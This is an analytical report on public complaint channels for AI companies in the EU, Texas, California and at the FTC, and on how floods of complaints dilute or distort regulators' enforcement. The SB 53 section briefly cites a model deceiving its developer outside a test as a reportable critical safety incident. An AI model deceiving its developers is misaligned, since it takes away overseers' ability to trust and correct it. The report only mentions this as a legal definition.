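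In the second case, a university researcher finds evidence that a developer released one of the most advanced models without evaluating its systemic risks. That would violate Article 55, which the AI Office enforces. But the researcher cannot use the public tool, and national authorities do not supervise general-purpose models. A company that built a product on the model could submit the same evidence through the downstream channel, and an employee of the developer could submit it through the whistleblower tool. The researcher can only write to the AI Office informally or publish her findings. Officials may act on either, but she would have none of a complainant's rights.

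This limit is defensible because insiders and business customers are more likely than the general public to have usable evidence, and few officials are qualified to assess it. But a skipped evaluation may not have hurt anyone yet, so outside researchers are among the few people with a reason to look for one. The people who can use the other two channels also have more to lose, since customers depend on the developer for its model and employees depend on it for their wages.

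### If the AI Office does not act

Article 85 requires only that complaints "shall be taken into account" in supervising the market, a much weaker duty than privacy regulators have. Under the amended AI Act, the AI Office "may" use its powers after a complaint. The Act sets no deadline for answering complainants and gives them no right of appeal, although it expressly gives companies the right to challenge inspections and fines in the EU's Court of Justice.

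A disappointed complainant's best option may be to persuade a national authority to take up the matter. If that authority has "well-founded and sufficient reasons" to suspect a violation, it can ask the AI Office to assess the case. The AI Office must then take "utmost account" of the request and say within four months whether it will act, with reasons if it will not. This duty is much firmer than the one it owes to members of the public. However, the national authority can decline to make the request, and the AI Office sends its answer to the country's official contact point, not to the complainant.

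A complainant could also turn to the European Ombudsman. According to PPC Land, the privacy statement for the downstream channel already allows for such cases. An Ombudsman inquiry would examine how the AI Office handled the complaint, not whether the company broke the law.

Article 85 leaves other legal remedies open. According to the accompanying recital, EU and national law already provide effective remedies for people whose rights an AI system has harmed. For example, someone who lost money because of a chatbot's advice might sue the company. Article 85 also lets people complain about violations that did not affect them, but these remedies are little help to them.

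Downstream providers have slightly stronger rights. If the European Commission opens proceedings after a downstream provider complains, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) requires it to let the provider express its views before closing them without a penalty. The right does not apply if the Commission never opens proceedings.

### Could a rival use the downstream channel?

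A company might file a complaint to hurt a competitor or to gain leverage in a dispute with its supplier. Many companies that build on a general-purpose model also compete with the model's developer, which may sell its own coding assistant or search tool. The Commission's instructions require a complainant to explain why it qualifies as a downstream provider, but they do not expressly require its product to use the model it complains about. A large AI developer might therefore qualify through a minor product that uses another company's model.

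A rival could gain a lot from a complaint, because in urgent cases the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening proceedings if there is a risk of serious damage and the evidence initially points to a violation. But the rival would have to convince the Commission on both points, and the signed form and the requirement to give reasons make it harder to file hundreds of vague accusations.

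A complainant also risks exposing its documents to the developer. If the Commission reaches preliminary findings against a developer, the developer can see every document those findings mention, with business secrets removed. A small group of its outside lawyers and technical experts can normally see the whole file without redactions. Anyone who volunteers documents agrees to this access. PPC Land reports that the Commission keeps the personal data in a complaint for ten years after closing the file. PPC Land also expects the exposure to affect how often companies complain about suppliers they depend on.

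These conditions probably deter honest complaints more than tactical ones. A start-up that relies on one developer's model could lose its supplier by complaining, while a large competitor with its own model risks much less. The channel seems more likely to receive too few complaints than too many, and some may come from companies with mixed motives. Those complaints may still be correct, since a competitor may be one of the few outsiders able to recognise a missing document or a poor evaluation.

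The Commission is still drafting the equivalent procedural rules for cases about AI systems. In November 2026 the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* asked the Commission to better protect third parties who supply information. The institute is an advocacy group that campaigns for stronger AI safety rules.

### Staff and duties

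The AI Office has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, Commission Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen said in a parliamentary reply reported in Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. The news site Forkast puts the total at roughly 165. In July 2026, Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* put the unit that evaluates models at 36 people. This may be the AI safety unit at a different date, or a count that leaves out some posts. None of these sources reports how many people read complaints.

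Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the policy group Pour Demain that found the planned staff and budget inadequate. The report recommended at least 160 people by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models alone, more than four times the number in Stan's article. The July amendments provide that the AI Office "shall be allocated adequate resources" without overriding the normal budget process, so they guarantee no particular sum.

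The AI Office has to divide its time between complaints and many other tasks. It evaluates models, receives reports of serious incidents from some developers, arranges pre-market checks of certain high-risk systems and helps write guidance. It can appoint outside experts or ask national authorities to investigate on its behalf. It can also recover the full cost of its work from a company that broke the rules, but nobody reimburses it for time spent on unfounded complaints.

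The AI Office's first known enforcement steps did not depend on public complaints. On August 24, 2026, it sent its first formal requests for information to general-purpose model developers, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by late November the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents: how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. These incidents had already made headlines around the world.

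Violations that never reach the news are harder to find. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and two other groups warn that the most demanding rules depend on developers' own declarations, and urge the EU to build the capacity to verify those declarations. Until it does, a whistleblower may be the only person who can tell officials that a declaration is false.

### National authorities

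EU countries had until August 2, 2025, to designate market surveillance authorities, the bodies that enforce product rules, for AI systems outside the AI Office's remit. Most missed the deadline. By March 2026, the Commission's list contained contact points for only eight of the 27 countries (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). Three of the eight, Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain, were still awaiting a final national decision that spring, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*.

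By June 17, nine countries had designated both of the authorities the Act requires, according to the website artificialintelligenceact.eu. Another 12 had appointed one or had plans under way, and six had designated none. One of the required authorities receives complaints and the other deals with the organisations that certify AI systems, so some of the 12 may have had no one to receive complaints.

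These gaps also affect the AI Office. It cannot usefully forward a complaint to a country that has no authority to handle it, and a country without a contact point cannot send the requests that the AI Office must answer within four months. The Commission can take legal action against countries that fail to designate an authority.

### Exposure to a flood

Filing a complaint with the AI Office is easy, but choosing the right channel is harder because the complainant needs to know who made the model inside a product, whether the product belongs to one of the largest platforms, and which article of the Act the company may have broken. PPC Land points out that the tool's description of its limits omits some exceptions in the law, such as the one for financial institutions. Many people will ask a chatbot for help, and it may send them to the wrong place, as probably happened with many of the 2,725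 misdirected complaints that the European Data Protection Supervisor received.

The same number of complaints would not overwhelm the AI Office. At 15 minutes each, they would take about 680 hours, less than half of one employee's working year. At two hours each, for instance because staff had to translate them and find the right national authority, they would occupy more than three employees for a year. That would be a serious burden only if it fell on the few dozen specialists who evaluate models.

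Complaints about systems the AI Office oversees would take longer to assess, but the Office does not have to investigate each one. If 10,000 people complained about the same chatbot, it could open a single investigation, or none. The weak duty in Article 85 protects its investigators from a flood better than privacy law protects investigators at privacy regulators. More of the harm would fall on complainants, because an important report could sit unread among thousands of others without anyone missing a legal deadline.

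The number of complaints in 2026 will not be a reliable basis for predicting later numbers, because many of the AI Act's rules do not yet apply. The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, begin in December 2027, and those for AI in certain regulated products begin in August 2028. Most complaints under these rules will go to national authorities.

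## Complaints about AI companies to American authorities

No single American agency oversees AI companies. People can complain about them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer protection law, or to a state attorney general. Texas has set up specific ways to file complaints about AI, and California lets the public report the most serious safety incidents. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have documented a coordinated flood of complaints against an AI company at any of these bodies, but they publish too little about the complaints they receive to rule one out.

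| Route | Who may use it | What the authority must do | What it may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI act | Consumers | Nothing for an individual complaint | Demand information, and sue if the company does not fix a violation within 60 days |
| Texas law on AI in government | Anyone | Review each complaint and decide whether to sue | Seek a court order, or cancel a supplier's contract |
| FTC | Anyone | Nothing for an individual complaint | Investigate and sue over unfair or deceptive practices |
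| California's SB 53 | Anyone | Nothing for a report from the public | Review the report |

Someone with a complaint about AI in lending or debt collection can also go to the CFPB.

### What a complaint can trigger in Texas

The Texas Responsible AI Governance Act took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans AI systems intended to encourage suicide, violence or crime, or to discriminate unlawfully. Other bans cover child sexual abuse material and "social scoring", in which a government rates people by their behaviour. Most of the bans depend on intent, so showing that hiring software rejects far more women than men does not by itself prove a violation. Many honest complaints will therefore describe harm that the act does not prohibit.

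Individuals cannot sue under the act. The Texas attorney general enforces it and must maintain a way for consumers to complain online. The Texas Legislature's *Chapter 552. Artificial Intelligence Protection*, which codifies these rules, allows him to respond to a complaint with a civil investigative demand, a binding request for information. He can ask a company what its system is for, what kind of data it was trained on, how well it performs, what its known limitations are and how the company monitors it after release.

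Tech Policy Press' *Texas Just Created a New Model for State AI Regulation* points out that one complaint is enough to give the attorney general legal grounds to investigate a company. Ten thousand more would give the attorney general no additional power, which reduces the reward for organising a flood. But a single forged complaint, or one from a competitor posing as a consumer, could provide those grounds to an attorney general who already wanted to investigate.

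If the Texas attorney general concludes that a company has broken the law, he must tell it in writing which provisions it violated and wait 60 days before suing. He cannot sue if the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and changes its internal policies to prevent a repeat. Otherwise a court can impose $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that could have been fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one that could not, plus up to $40,000 a day if the violation continues. Infonaligy's compliance guide *TRAIGA Enforcement Starts September 1* wrongly suggests that companies owe the lower penalty even if they fix the problem in time.

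The act also has an unusual defence under which a company is not liable if it discovers the violation through its own testing, or through feedback from someone "who believes a violation has occurred". On a literal reading, a user who complains to the company first may give it this defence. A company might also argue that a complaint passed on by the attorney general counts as feedback.

### When the Texas complaint mechanism opened

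The Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149* took effect on January 1, 2026, but gave the attorney general until September 1 to put the complaint mechanism online. Accounts of the act differ on whether the mechanism opened in January or September, and Infonaligy's guide treats the September deadline as a launch date.

In March 2025 the Texas Attorney General's complaint page did not mention AI, although it already had online forms for deceptive business practices and privacy violations. A development copy of the page from June 24, 2026, directed complaints about AI systems to the privacy form. Web developers often use such copies to test changes, so it is uncertain when the public page changed. But the office had at least prepared the AI option more than two months before the deadline, and had added it to an existing form instead of building a separate portal.

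According to the page, complainants receive a reference number and may never hear from the office again. Staff review complaints "for informational purposes", to help the attorney general monitor consumer protection problems across the state. Complaints are public under Texas law, so outsiders can check them for copied text or repeated names, as a blogger did with the FCC's indecency complaints.

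### The second Texas route

A separate law, the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 1964*, took effect on September 1, 2025, and mainly governs how state and local agencies use AI. It added Section 2054.710 to the Government Code, and that section requires the attorney general to set up a web page for complaints about AI systems. People can report, for instance, that a system unlawfully harmed them or infringed their constitutional rights. The attorney general uses the privacy form for AI complaints in general, which suggests that the form serves both laws.

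This law imposes firmer duties than the AI act. The attorney general must review every complaint submitted through the page, decide whether to ask a court to stop a violation, and send the complaint to the Department of Information Resources, the state's IT department. The complainant may ask that department for an explanation.

If a company that supplies AI to a state agency breaks the law and fails to correct the problem after two notices, each allowing 30 days, the agency may cancel the contract. Repeat offenders can lose the right to sell to the state. Someone harmed by a chatbot at home can complain through the complaint page, but these penalties apply only if the case also involves a state agency or its supplier.

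### Who would read the complaints

The attorney general's office told legislators it would need 12 more employees to carry out the AI act, including four lawyers and only one investigator, according to the Legislative Budget Board's *Fiscal Note, 89th Legislative Regular Session* (2025). The office also wanted $4 million a year for outside experts, more than three times the combined salaries of the 12 employees, and a one-time sum of about $4.1 million for technology, including the complaint mechanism. These figures were estimates. Agencies do not have to carry out their duties under the act in any year when the legislature does not fund those duties.

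For the second route, the Legislative Budget Board's estimate for an earlier version of the bill expected the IT department to need one specialist to manage complaints and coordinate explanations. The attorney general's office expected to handle its own legal work with existing resources. If each explanation took an hour, about 1,800 requests would fill the specialist's year. One mass filer sent the US Education Department's civil rights office more than three times that many complaints in fiscal 2016. A flood of complaints could therefore strain Texas's IT department while adding little work for the attorney general's lawyers.

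### Enforcement without the new mechanism

The attorney general, Ken Paxton, can pursue AI companies without the AI act. On October 23, 2026, Texas sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's older law on deceptive trade practices. The suit alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards were failing (Smalley, 2026, *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*). Texas wants up to $10,000 per violation, a ban on access for minors, and approval of new models by a court-appointed expert. The AI act's 60-day period does not appear to cover claims under the older law.

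Paxton was running for the US Senate at the time, and Elon Musk, whose company competes with OpenAI, was helping to pay for his campaign, according to Klibanoff (2026), in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI*. Texas had taken no action against Musk's chatbot, Grok, which had been criticized for producing sexual deepfakes. Klibanoff does not mention consumer complaints among the reasons for the suit. This suggests that the number of complaints may matter less to an elected enforcer than who the target is, though it does not show that the allegations against OpenAI are wrong.

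Other states have also used general laws. Kentucky's attorney general sued a chatbot company in January 2026, eight days after the state's new privacy law took effect, according to Troutman Pepper Locke's *Kentucky AG Files Lawsuit Against AI Chatbot*.

### Consumer reports to the FTC

The FTC stores consumer reports, including those collected by other organisations, in a database called Consumer Sentinel, which other law enforcement agencies can search. The FTC does not settle individual disputes, and the usual American rule on enforcement discretion lets it decline to act on a complaint. An FTC representative told the news site FedScoop that the data "help target our investigatory resources", but did not say whether officials were using them to investigate any particular AI service.

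The complaints about chatbots that FedScoop published vary widely. Some customers objected to usage limits or could not reach customer support. Others described disturbing conversations, including one that took place after a son's funeral. Some people complained about cryptocurrency services they had confused with Musk's company xAI, so a simple count of complaints naming xAI would include some about other companies.

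Gizmodo's *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’* draws on another set of complaints, about ChatGPT, which the site obtained through a freedom of information request. Some describe difficulties with mental illness. These complaints can alert officials to a danger they had not considered, but a short complaint rarely contains enough to establish what the chatbot wrote or whether it caused the harm. Investigators would need the full conversation and some knowledge of the person's health before they used the chatbot.

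The known number of complaints is small. WIRED reported in October 2025 that the FTC had received 200 complaints mentioning ChatGPT between its release in November 2022 and August 2025, by which time the chatbot had about 700 million weekly users. The CFPB, by comparison, received about 18,000 complaints a day in 2025. Few ChatGPT users may think of complaining to the FTC, which does not get them a reply from the company or a refund.

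### From an organised complaint to an investigation

Advocacy groups can file long, detailed complaints. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) describes a 67-page complaint about AI companions, which are chatbots designed to act as friends or partners. A group can test a product, save the conversations and explain which law the company may have broken. This gives investigators a starting point that hundreds of short reports may not, although it counts as only one complaint.

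In June 2025 a coalition led by the Consumer Federation of America asked the FTC and the state attorneys general to investigate chatbots posing as therapists on Character.AI and Meta's AI Studio. The groups alleged that the bots claimed to be licensed and falsely promised confidentiality.

Paxton opened an investigation into the same two companies on August 18. Hudson Cook's *Texas AG Opens Investigation into AI Developers* describes his allegations that the chatbots may have impersonated licensed professionals, invented credentials and offered confidential counselling while the companies logged and exploited the conversations. He sent both companies civil investigative demands under general consumer law, more than four months before the AI act took effect.

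On September 11 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Meta and Character.AI's developer, to provide information about companion chatbots, according to an SQ Magazine report based on the agency's announcement. The FTC issued the orders under section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law.

The coalition's complaint probably influenced the Texas investigation, because the companies and allegations match closely. Its effect on the FTC is less certain. The federal inquiry was broader and focused on children and teenagers, and by then families had sued over teenagers' deaths and Reuters had reported that Meta's internal rules allowed romantic conversations with minors. Paxton has since sued or settled with Meta over safeguards for users, especially children, but that case may not have resulted from the August investigation.

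### What else prompts the FTC to act

The FTC's largest known investigation of AI companies seems to have begun with safety incidents. In the summer of 2026, the FTC opened an inquiry into whether Anthropic, OpenAI and others had treated consumers unfairly or deceptively, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarises television news reports. Anthropic and OpenAI had both reported incidents themselves. The FTC also planned to seek information from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. In October, the FTC demanded documents from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent incidents, according to Curi (2026) in *Scoop*.

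Complaints may have influenced what investigators chose to ask, since the investigators could have searched the database first. But the companies' own disclosures probably mattered more, because consumers cannot see most of what happens in an AI company's tests.

Members of Congress also press the agency directly. In February 2026 the leaders of the Senate's committee on ageing wrote to it with concerns about the safety of older adults and people with disabilities (Scott and Gillibrand, 2026, *Letter to FTC re AI Chatbots*).

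A flood could also reach the FTC through its requests for comment. In July 2026 the agency invited comments on a proposed policy statement about alleged political bias in chatbots, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots* (2026). The subject is partisan enough to attract organised campaigns. However, the Administrative Procedure Act generally exempts policy statements from the comment process required for binding rules, so a flood there would create fewer legal obligations than the flood of net neutrality comments did.

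### Safety incidents in California and New York

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, regulates developers of the most advanced AI models. It directs the state's Office of Emergency Services to create a way for developers and members of the public to report a "critical safety incident". Examples include death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer outside a test in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely.

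A public report must include the date of the incident, a short description and the reasons it qualifies. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review those from the public. If thousands of people reported an ordinary chatbot error, officials could set their reports aside and continue with the developers'. As at the EU AI Office, they might miss a serious report among them. The public would have trouble noticing, because the law keeps incident reports confidential and requires only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027.

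Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. His department's privacy unit has about seven lawyers, according to Bloomberg Government's *California, Texas Lead 2026 Privacy Enforcement Efforts*. They can draw on colleagues in consumer protection, and the department could assign SB 53 cases to other lawyers.

New York's equivalent is the RAISE Act. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours but gave the public no way to report them. The governor signed it that December on the understanding that amendments would bring it closer to California's law. It is unclear whether these amendments added a way for the public to report incidents.

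### Evidence of a flood

Orrick's *State Attorney General Update* (2026) reports that a coalition of state attorneys general described states as "first responders to consumer complaints" in a letter opposing federal limits on state AI laws. The attorneys general were arguing to keep their powers, and they have an interest in appearing overworked by AI complaints. Their description may be true, but it does not show how many complaints they receive.

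The small number of ChatGPT complaints makes a large flood at the FTC before August 2025 unlikely, unless it concerned other AI products. It is weaker evidence about 2026, when more people used chatbots and could have AI agents file complaints for them. A coalition coordinated the therapy chatbot complaint, but one detailed document does not overwhelm an authority.

Texas will probably provide the first official count. By November 30 of every even-numbered year, the attorney general must report to the legislature on the complaints received through the government AI page, how they were resolved and any enforcement that followed. No 2026 report appears to have been made public by early December. People use the same form to complain about AI, data breaches and other privacy problems, so staff will have to separate out the AI complaints before they can tell whether one person or campaign sent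 a large share of them.

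## How floods changed enforcement: the cases compared

The floods' effect on how authorities handle complaints is clearer than their effect on which companies faced enforcement. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) at the US Department of Education and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) both said they adopted new procedures because of the number of complaints. Connecting complaint volume to a particular fine or vote is usually much harder.

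| Case | Who filed | Genuine names? | Duty to respond | What the authority did | Evidence that volume caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC, indecency, 2003–06 | Mostly members of one advocacy group | Apparently yes | Little: the FCC may choose what to enforce | Proposed record fines, later dismissed over a million complaints | Mixed: much of the enforcement began before the surge |
| FCC, net neutrality, 2017 | Industry contractors and one student | Mostly no | Must answer significant comments | Repealed the rules | Weak: the chairman had already proposed repeal |
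| OCR, 2016–18 | Three people filed 41% of complaints in fiscal 2016 | Yes | Firm: its own regulation promises a prompt investigation | Dismissed 711 complaints, later reopened nearly all | Strong: the dismissal rule targeted mass filers |
| CFPB, 2019–26 | Consumers, some through credit repair firms | Mostly, as far as is known | Firm: Congress requires a response | Added warnings and identity checks, stopped publishing narratives | Fairly strong for the warnings and checks, weak for the narratives |
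| South Coast air district, 2025 | An advocacy platform, for an unnamed client | Disputed | These were comments, not complaints | Rejected the rules 7–5 | Weak: the board faced many other pressures |
| European privacy regulators, 2025–26 | Individuals, some using chatbots | Apparently yes | Firm: must handle every complaint | Screened submissions and sent standard replies, with some delays | Fairly strong for delays, none for dropped investigations |
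| EU AI Office, 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Weak: must take complaints into account | Requested information from developers | No known flood |
| US authorities and AI companies, 2025–26 | Individuals and advocacy groups | Unknown | Mostly none | Opened investigations and sued | No known flood |

Only four of the cases are known floods of complaints. Two others involve no known flood, and two concern comments on proposed rules. Four is too few for firm conclusions, but these cases suggest that the legal duty to respond affects how an authority copes. OCR, the CFPB and Austria's privacy regulator all had to deal with each complaint, and all three turned some away or added steps before filing. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had more freedom to wait and let well over a million complaints pile up, although it was also waiting for the courts.

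### Dilution, displacement and exclusion

A flood can weaken enforcement through dilution, in which serious complaints get lost among the others. It can also cause displacement, in which the authority prioritises the company with the most complaints over companies that did more harm. A third effect is exclusion, in which the authority's defences against the flood also keep out people with genuine grievances.

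Floods may cause staff to miss serious complaints, but this dilution is hard to document because nobody knows what an unread complaint contained. Berlin's privacy authority and OCR's regional offices reported strain. The CFPB says spurious complaints get in the way of real ones, but gives no example of a serious complaint that staff missed.

The FCC's indecency fines are the best example of displacement, because an advocacy group's alerts strongly influenced which programmes the agency examined. Even in this case, officials rejected some of the complaints.

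The record of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is evidence against displacement. The agency calculates that credit reporting complaints grew by 3,654% between 2019 and 2025. Mondaq's *Analyzing 10 Years of CFPB Enforcement Activity* reports that when the agency had received nearly 4 million complaints, more than half of them about consumer reporting, the subject accounted for only 2% of its litigation. The article concludes that complaint volume was not the main influence on enforcement priorities. That is probably right, but the 2% figure exaggerates the gap between complaints and litigation. Most credit reporting complaints concern three companies, so a few lawsuits could cover the conduct behind millions of them.

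Exclusion is best documented at OCR, which dropped 44 cases in which schools were already negotiating a settlement. The FCC similarly kept consumers' complaints about internet providers out of the net neutrality record. But the European Ombudsman's defence, a switch to an online form, seems to have kept out few complaints within the office's mandate.

### Dilution in numbers

Suppose an office receives 1,000 complaints, of which 100 are serious, and has enough staff to review 200 fully. It first screens all 1,000 quickly. The screen flags 80% of the serious complaints (80) and 10% of the other 900 (90). Staff can review all 170 flagged complaints, so they find 80 serious ones and miss the 20 the screen did not flag.

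If 9,000 spurious complaints are added, the screen still flags the same 80 serious complaints, but it also flags 10% of the 9,900 others, or 990. Staff can review only 200 of the 1,070 flagged complaints. If they choose at random, they find about 15 serious ones (80 × 200 ÷ 1,070).

The losses begin well before the flood reaches that size:

| Spurious complaints added | Complaints flagged | Serious complaints found |
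|---|---|---|
| 0 | 170 | 80 |
| 300 | 200 | 80 |
| 1,000 | 270 | 59 |
| 3,000 | 470 | 34 |
| 9,000 | 1,070 | 15 |

The first 300 spurious complaints do no harm because the office has room for 30 more reviews. After that, the number of serious complaints it finds falls quickly, then more slowly. An organiser trying to hide a serious complaint would therefore get much of the effect from the first few thousand submissions.

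The office could find all 80 again with the same staff only if the screen raised no more than 120 false alarms among the 9,900 complaints that are not serious. The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 10% to about 1.2% (120 ÷ 9,900) without the screen missing additional serious complaints. That is difficult because a stricter screen usually rejects some serious complaints too.

### How real offices differ

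Added complaints can be serious, unlike those in the example. One woman filed more website complaints with OCR than anyone else, and her complaints led to more than 1,000 agreements with institutions. An office in that position has more real violations than it can pursue and has to decide which are most urgent.

The example also assumes that the screen is as likely to flag a spurious complaint as any other non-serious complaint. Identical letters would do much less damage because software can group them, but reworded complaints are harder to group. Park (2026), in *AI-generated complaints create new headaches for insurers*, reports that one Korean policyholder sent an insurer dozens of complaints about essentially the same dispute over several months, each slightly reworded with AI. Korean insurers must review every allegation and respond formally, so rewording a complaint creates work even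 when the dispute is the same.

Real offices do not choose complaints at random either. The US Labor Department's Wage and Hour Division, which enforces minimum wage and overtime law, lost a quarter of its investigators between 2010 and 2019. It kept up its casework partly by not investigating low-priority complaints, according to the GAO, Congress's audit agency. If staff can tell which flagged complaints are most serious, they will find more than 15. But priorities can vary between offices. GAO's *Fair Labor Standards Act* reports that the department declined about 20% of complaints from 2014 to 2019, that the rate varied widely by region, and that officials did not systematically record their reasons.

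Other assumptions make the example too optimistic. It assumes that screening takes no time, but if sorting a complaint takes five minutes, the extra 9,000 take 750 hours. At eight hours each, about 94 full reviews could be done in that time. The office could then complete only 106 and would find about eight serious complaints instead of 15. The example also assumes that a full review always gives the right answer.

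Finally, it counts complaints rather than violations, which are what an authority ultimately cares about. Several people may report the same violation, and staff need to read only one of their complaints to learn of it. During the flood, staff have about an 80% chance of reviewing at least one of eight flagged complaints about the same violation, but only a 19% chance of reviewing a flagged complaint that is the only one about its violation. Dilution is therefore most likely to make staff miss violations that only one person reports, such as an insider or the first victim of a new practice.

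### Who complains

Most people who suffer a violation never tell an authority. *Amplifying Consumers' Voice* (Grosz and Raval, 2024) cites a survey in which only 5% of American fraud victims said they had complained to a government agency or the Better Business Bureau, a non-profit that takes complaints about companies. According to surveys cited in the European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026), between 5% and 11% of discrimination victims in the EU report it, and the rest stay silent mostly because they expect nothing to change.

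Employees complain to authorities even less often. *Labor Standards Compliance and Worker Complaints* (Weil, Costa and Schneider, 2026) surveyed American retail and food service workers and found labour violations affecting 38% of them. About a quarter of those affected complained, mainly to their managers, and only 1.4% went to a state or federal agency. The paper links the low rate of complaints to fear of retaliation. Unionised workers were eight times as likely as other workers to complain to the government.

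These rates would matter less if every group of victims complained equally often, because counts would then still rank companies correctly. Raval (2018), in *Whose Voice Do We Hear in the Marketplace?*, tested this using nine fraud cases in which investigators had obtained the companies' own customer records. Raval, an economist at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), could therefore compare the people who complained with all the known victims. Six of the cases show how widely the complaint rate varied:

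| Case | Victims | Complaints | Complaints per 1,000 victims | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (company not named) | 12,311,307 | 4,271 | 0.35 | $40–90 |
| WinFixer (computer security) | 304,493 | 1,062 | 3.5 | $60 |
| SimplePure (dietary supplements) | 681,124 | 650 | 0.95 | $90 |
| Platinum (payday loan applications) | 69,576 | 510 | 7.3 | $110 |
| AdvStrategy (business opportunities) | 11,361 | 322 | 28.3 | $2,200 |
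| MoneyNow (business opportunities) | 1,801 | 259 | 143.8 | $2,800 |

MoneyNow's victims were about 400 times as likely to complain as those in Case B. People who lose thousands of dollars almost certainly notice, while those who lose $40 may never see the charge on a bank statement.

Ranking these companies by complaints would put some in the wrong order, even though no organised campaign was involved. WinFixer drew more complaints than SimplePure, although it had fewer than half as many victims and they lost less on average. Platinum also drew more complaints than AdvStrategy, but multiplying victims by average loss gives total losses of about $8 million for Platinum and $25 million for AdvStrategy.

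The study probably understates the problem. It includes only companies that had drawn at least 150 complaints and had already faced legal action, so it leaves out any fraud that hardly anyone reported.

Complaint rates also varied with the racial and ethnic makeup of neighbourhoods. Controlling for income, education and other local characteristics, Raval estimates that complaints per victim fall by 61% as the share of Black residents in a zip code rises from 0% to 100%, and by 43% for the same rise in the share of Hispanic residents. The gaps persisted when victims had lost thousands of dollars, so it is unlikely that they arose because victims didn't know about the fraud or where to complain. Distrust of government does not explain them well either, because complaints to the Better Business Bureau followed a similar pattern. Raval suggests that people in these areas may feel more alienated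 from society in general, but he has only limited evidence for this.

Raw complaint rates can hide this gap. CFPB's *Consumer Complaint Submission Patterns Vary by Demographic Characteristics of Census Tract* reports that the neighbourhoods with the highest share of Black residents submit the most complaints per resident. This is compatible with Raval's result if people in those neighbourhoods are victims much more often. He estimates that complaints from majority-Black areas should count about twice as much as those from a typical zip code. With such weights, heavily Black areas have more than three times the victimisation rate of areas with few Black residents, although their unweighted complaint rate is only slightly higher.

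The same weights may not work for every authority. Raval found in a separate study of millions of complaints that the CFPB received a far larger share of its complaints from Black and college-educated areas than the FTC or the Better Business Bureau did.

Complaint totals also depend on the design of the complaint form. In October 2020 the FTC replaced a seven-step online process with a two-step one and stressed that reports help protect other people. Grosz and Raval found that completed online complaints rose by 28% in the following month. The number of visitors did not change, but more of them completed a complaint. Fraud presumably did not rise by 28% in that month, so the increase in complaints would have been a misleading measure of the change in fraud.

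The redesign also brought in more complaints about telemarketing and impostor scams, which rarely cost the person reporting them any money. The new complaints were 36% shorter and easier to read, which suggests that the old form had discouraged less sophisticated consumers. If so, an authority that makes its form harder to complete during a flood may lose these people's complaints first. However, the easier form did not close the racial gap, as the increase was, if anything, smaller among Black and Latino consumers than among white and Asian ones.

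### What complaint counts predict

Complaint counts can reveal which workplaces, officers or businesses break the rules, but their reliability varies greatly. *Exploring the Complaints and Compliance Gap under U.S. Workplace Policies* compared worker complaints with actual compliance across American industries and found that compliance explained only a relatively small part of the differences in complaint activity. An office that sent its inspectors to the industries with the most complaints would therefore often miss those with the most violations. The Wage and Hour Division partly avoids this by directing most of its work at low-wage industries where violations are common but workers seldom complain.

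Individual complaints can still lead inspectors to real dangers when staff judge which ones to pursue. GAO's *OSHA's Complaint Response Policies* reports that the federal workplace safety agency found serious violations at half the worksites it inspected after complaints. Staff had already chosen which complaints deserved an inspection, so the figure does not mean that half of all complaints are accurate.

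The best evidence in favour of counting complaints comes from the Chicago police. Rozema and Schanzenbach (2018), in *Good Cop, Bad Cop*, examined more than 50,000 civilian allegations against officers to test whether they predicted later civil rights lawsuits. They adjusted for each officer's assignment, since officers who patrol dangerous districts have more confrontations. The 1% of officers with the most allegations after this adjustment generated almost five times the expected number of payouts and over four times the expected damages. Among the bottom 80%, allegations did not predict lawsuits.

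Complaint counts may therefore identify extreme cases even when they are useless for ranking the rest. But they work best when complaints arise from separate encounters. An organised campaign could push an average company into the top 1%, and adjusting for its size or number of customers would not correct that.

Chicago also provides unusually direct evidence that a filing requirement can exclude informative complaints. The city dismissed about 55% of allegations because the complainant did not swear an affidavit, a formal statement that carries a risk of prosecution for lying. The requirement was meant to remove false allegations, but unsworn allegations predicted lawsuits as well as sworn ones. *Good cop, bad cop* (2019), a summary by the American Economic Association, says the requirement may intimidate many complainants.

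Officials upheld only 2.4% of the civilian allegations in the data, yet together the allegations identified the officers most likely to cost the city money. Similarly, a low success rate during a flood is only weak evidence that the complaints lack useful information.

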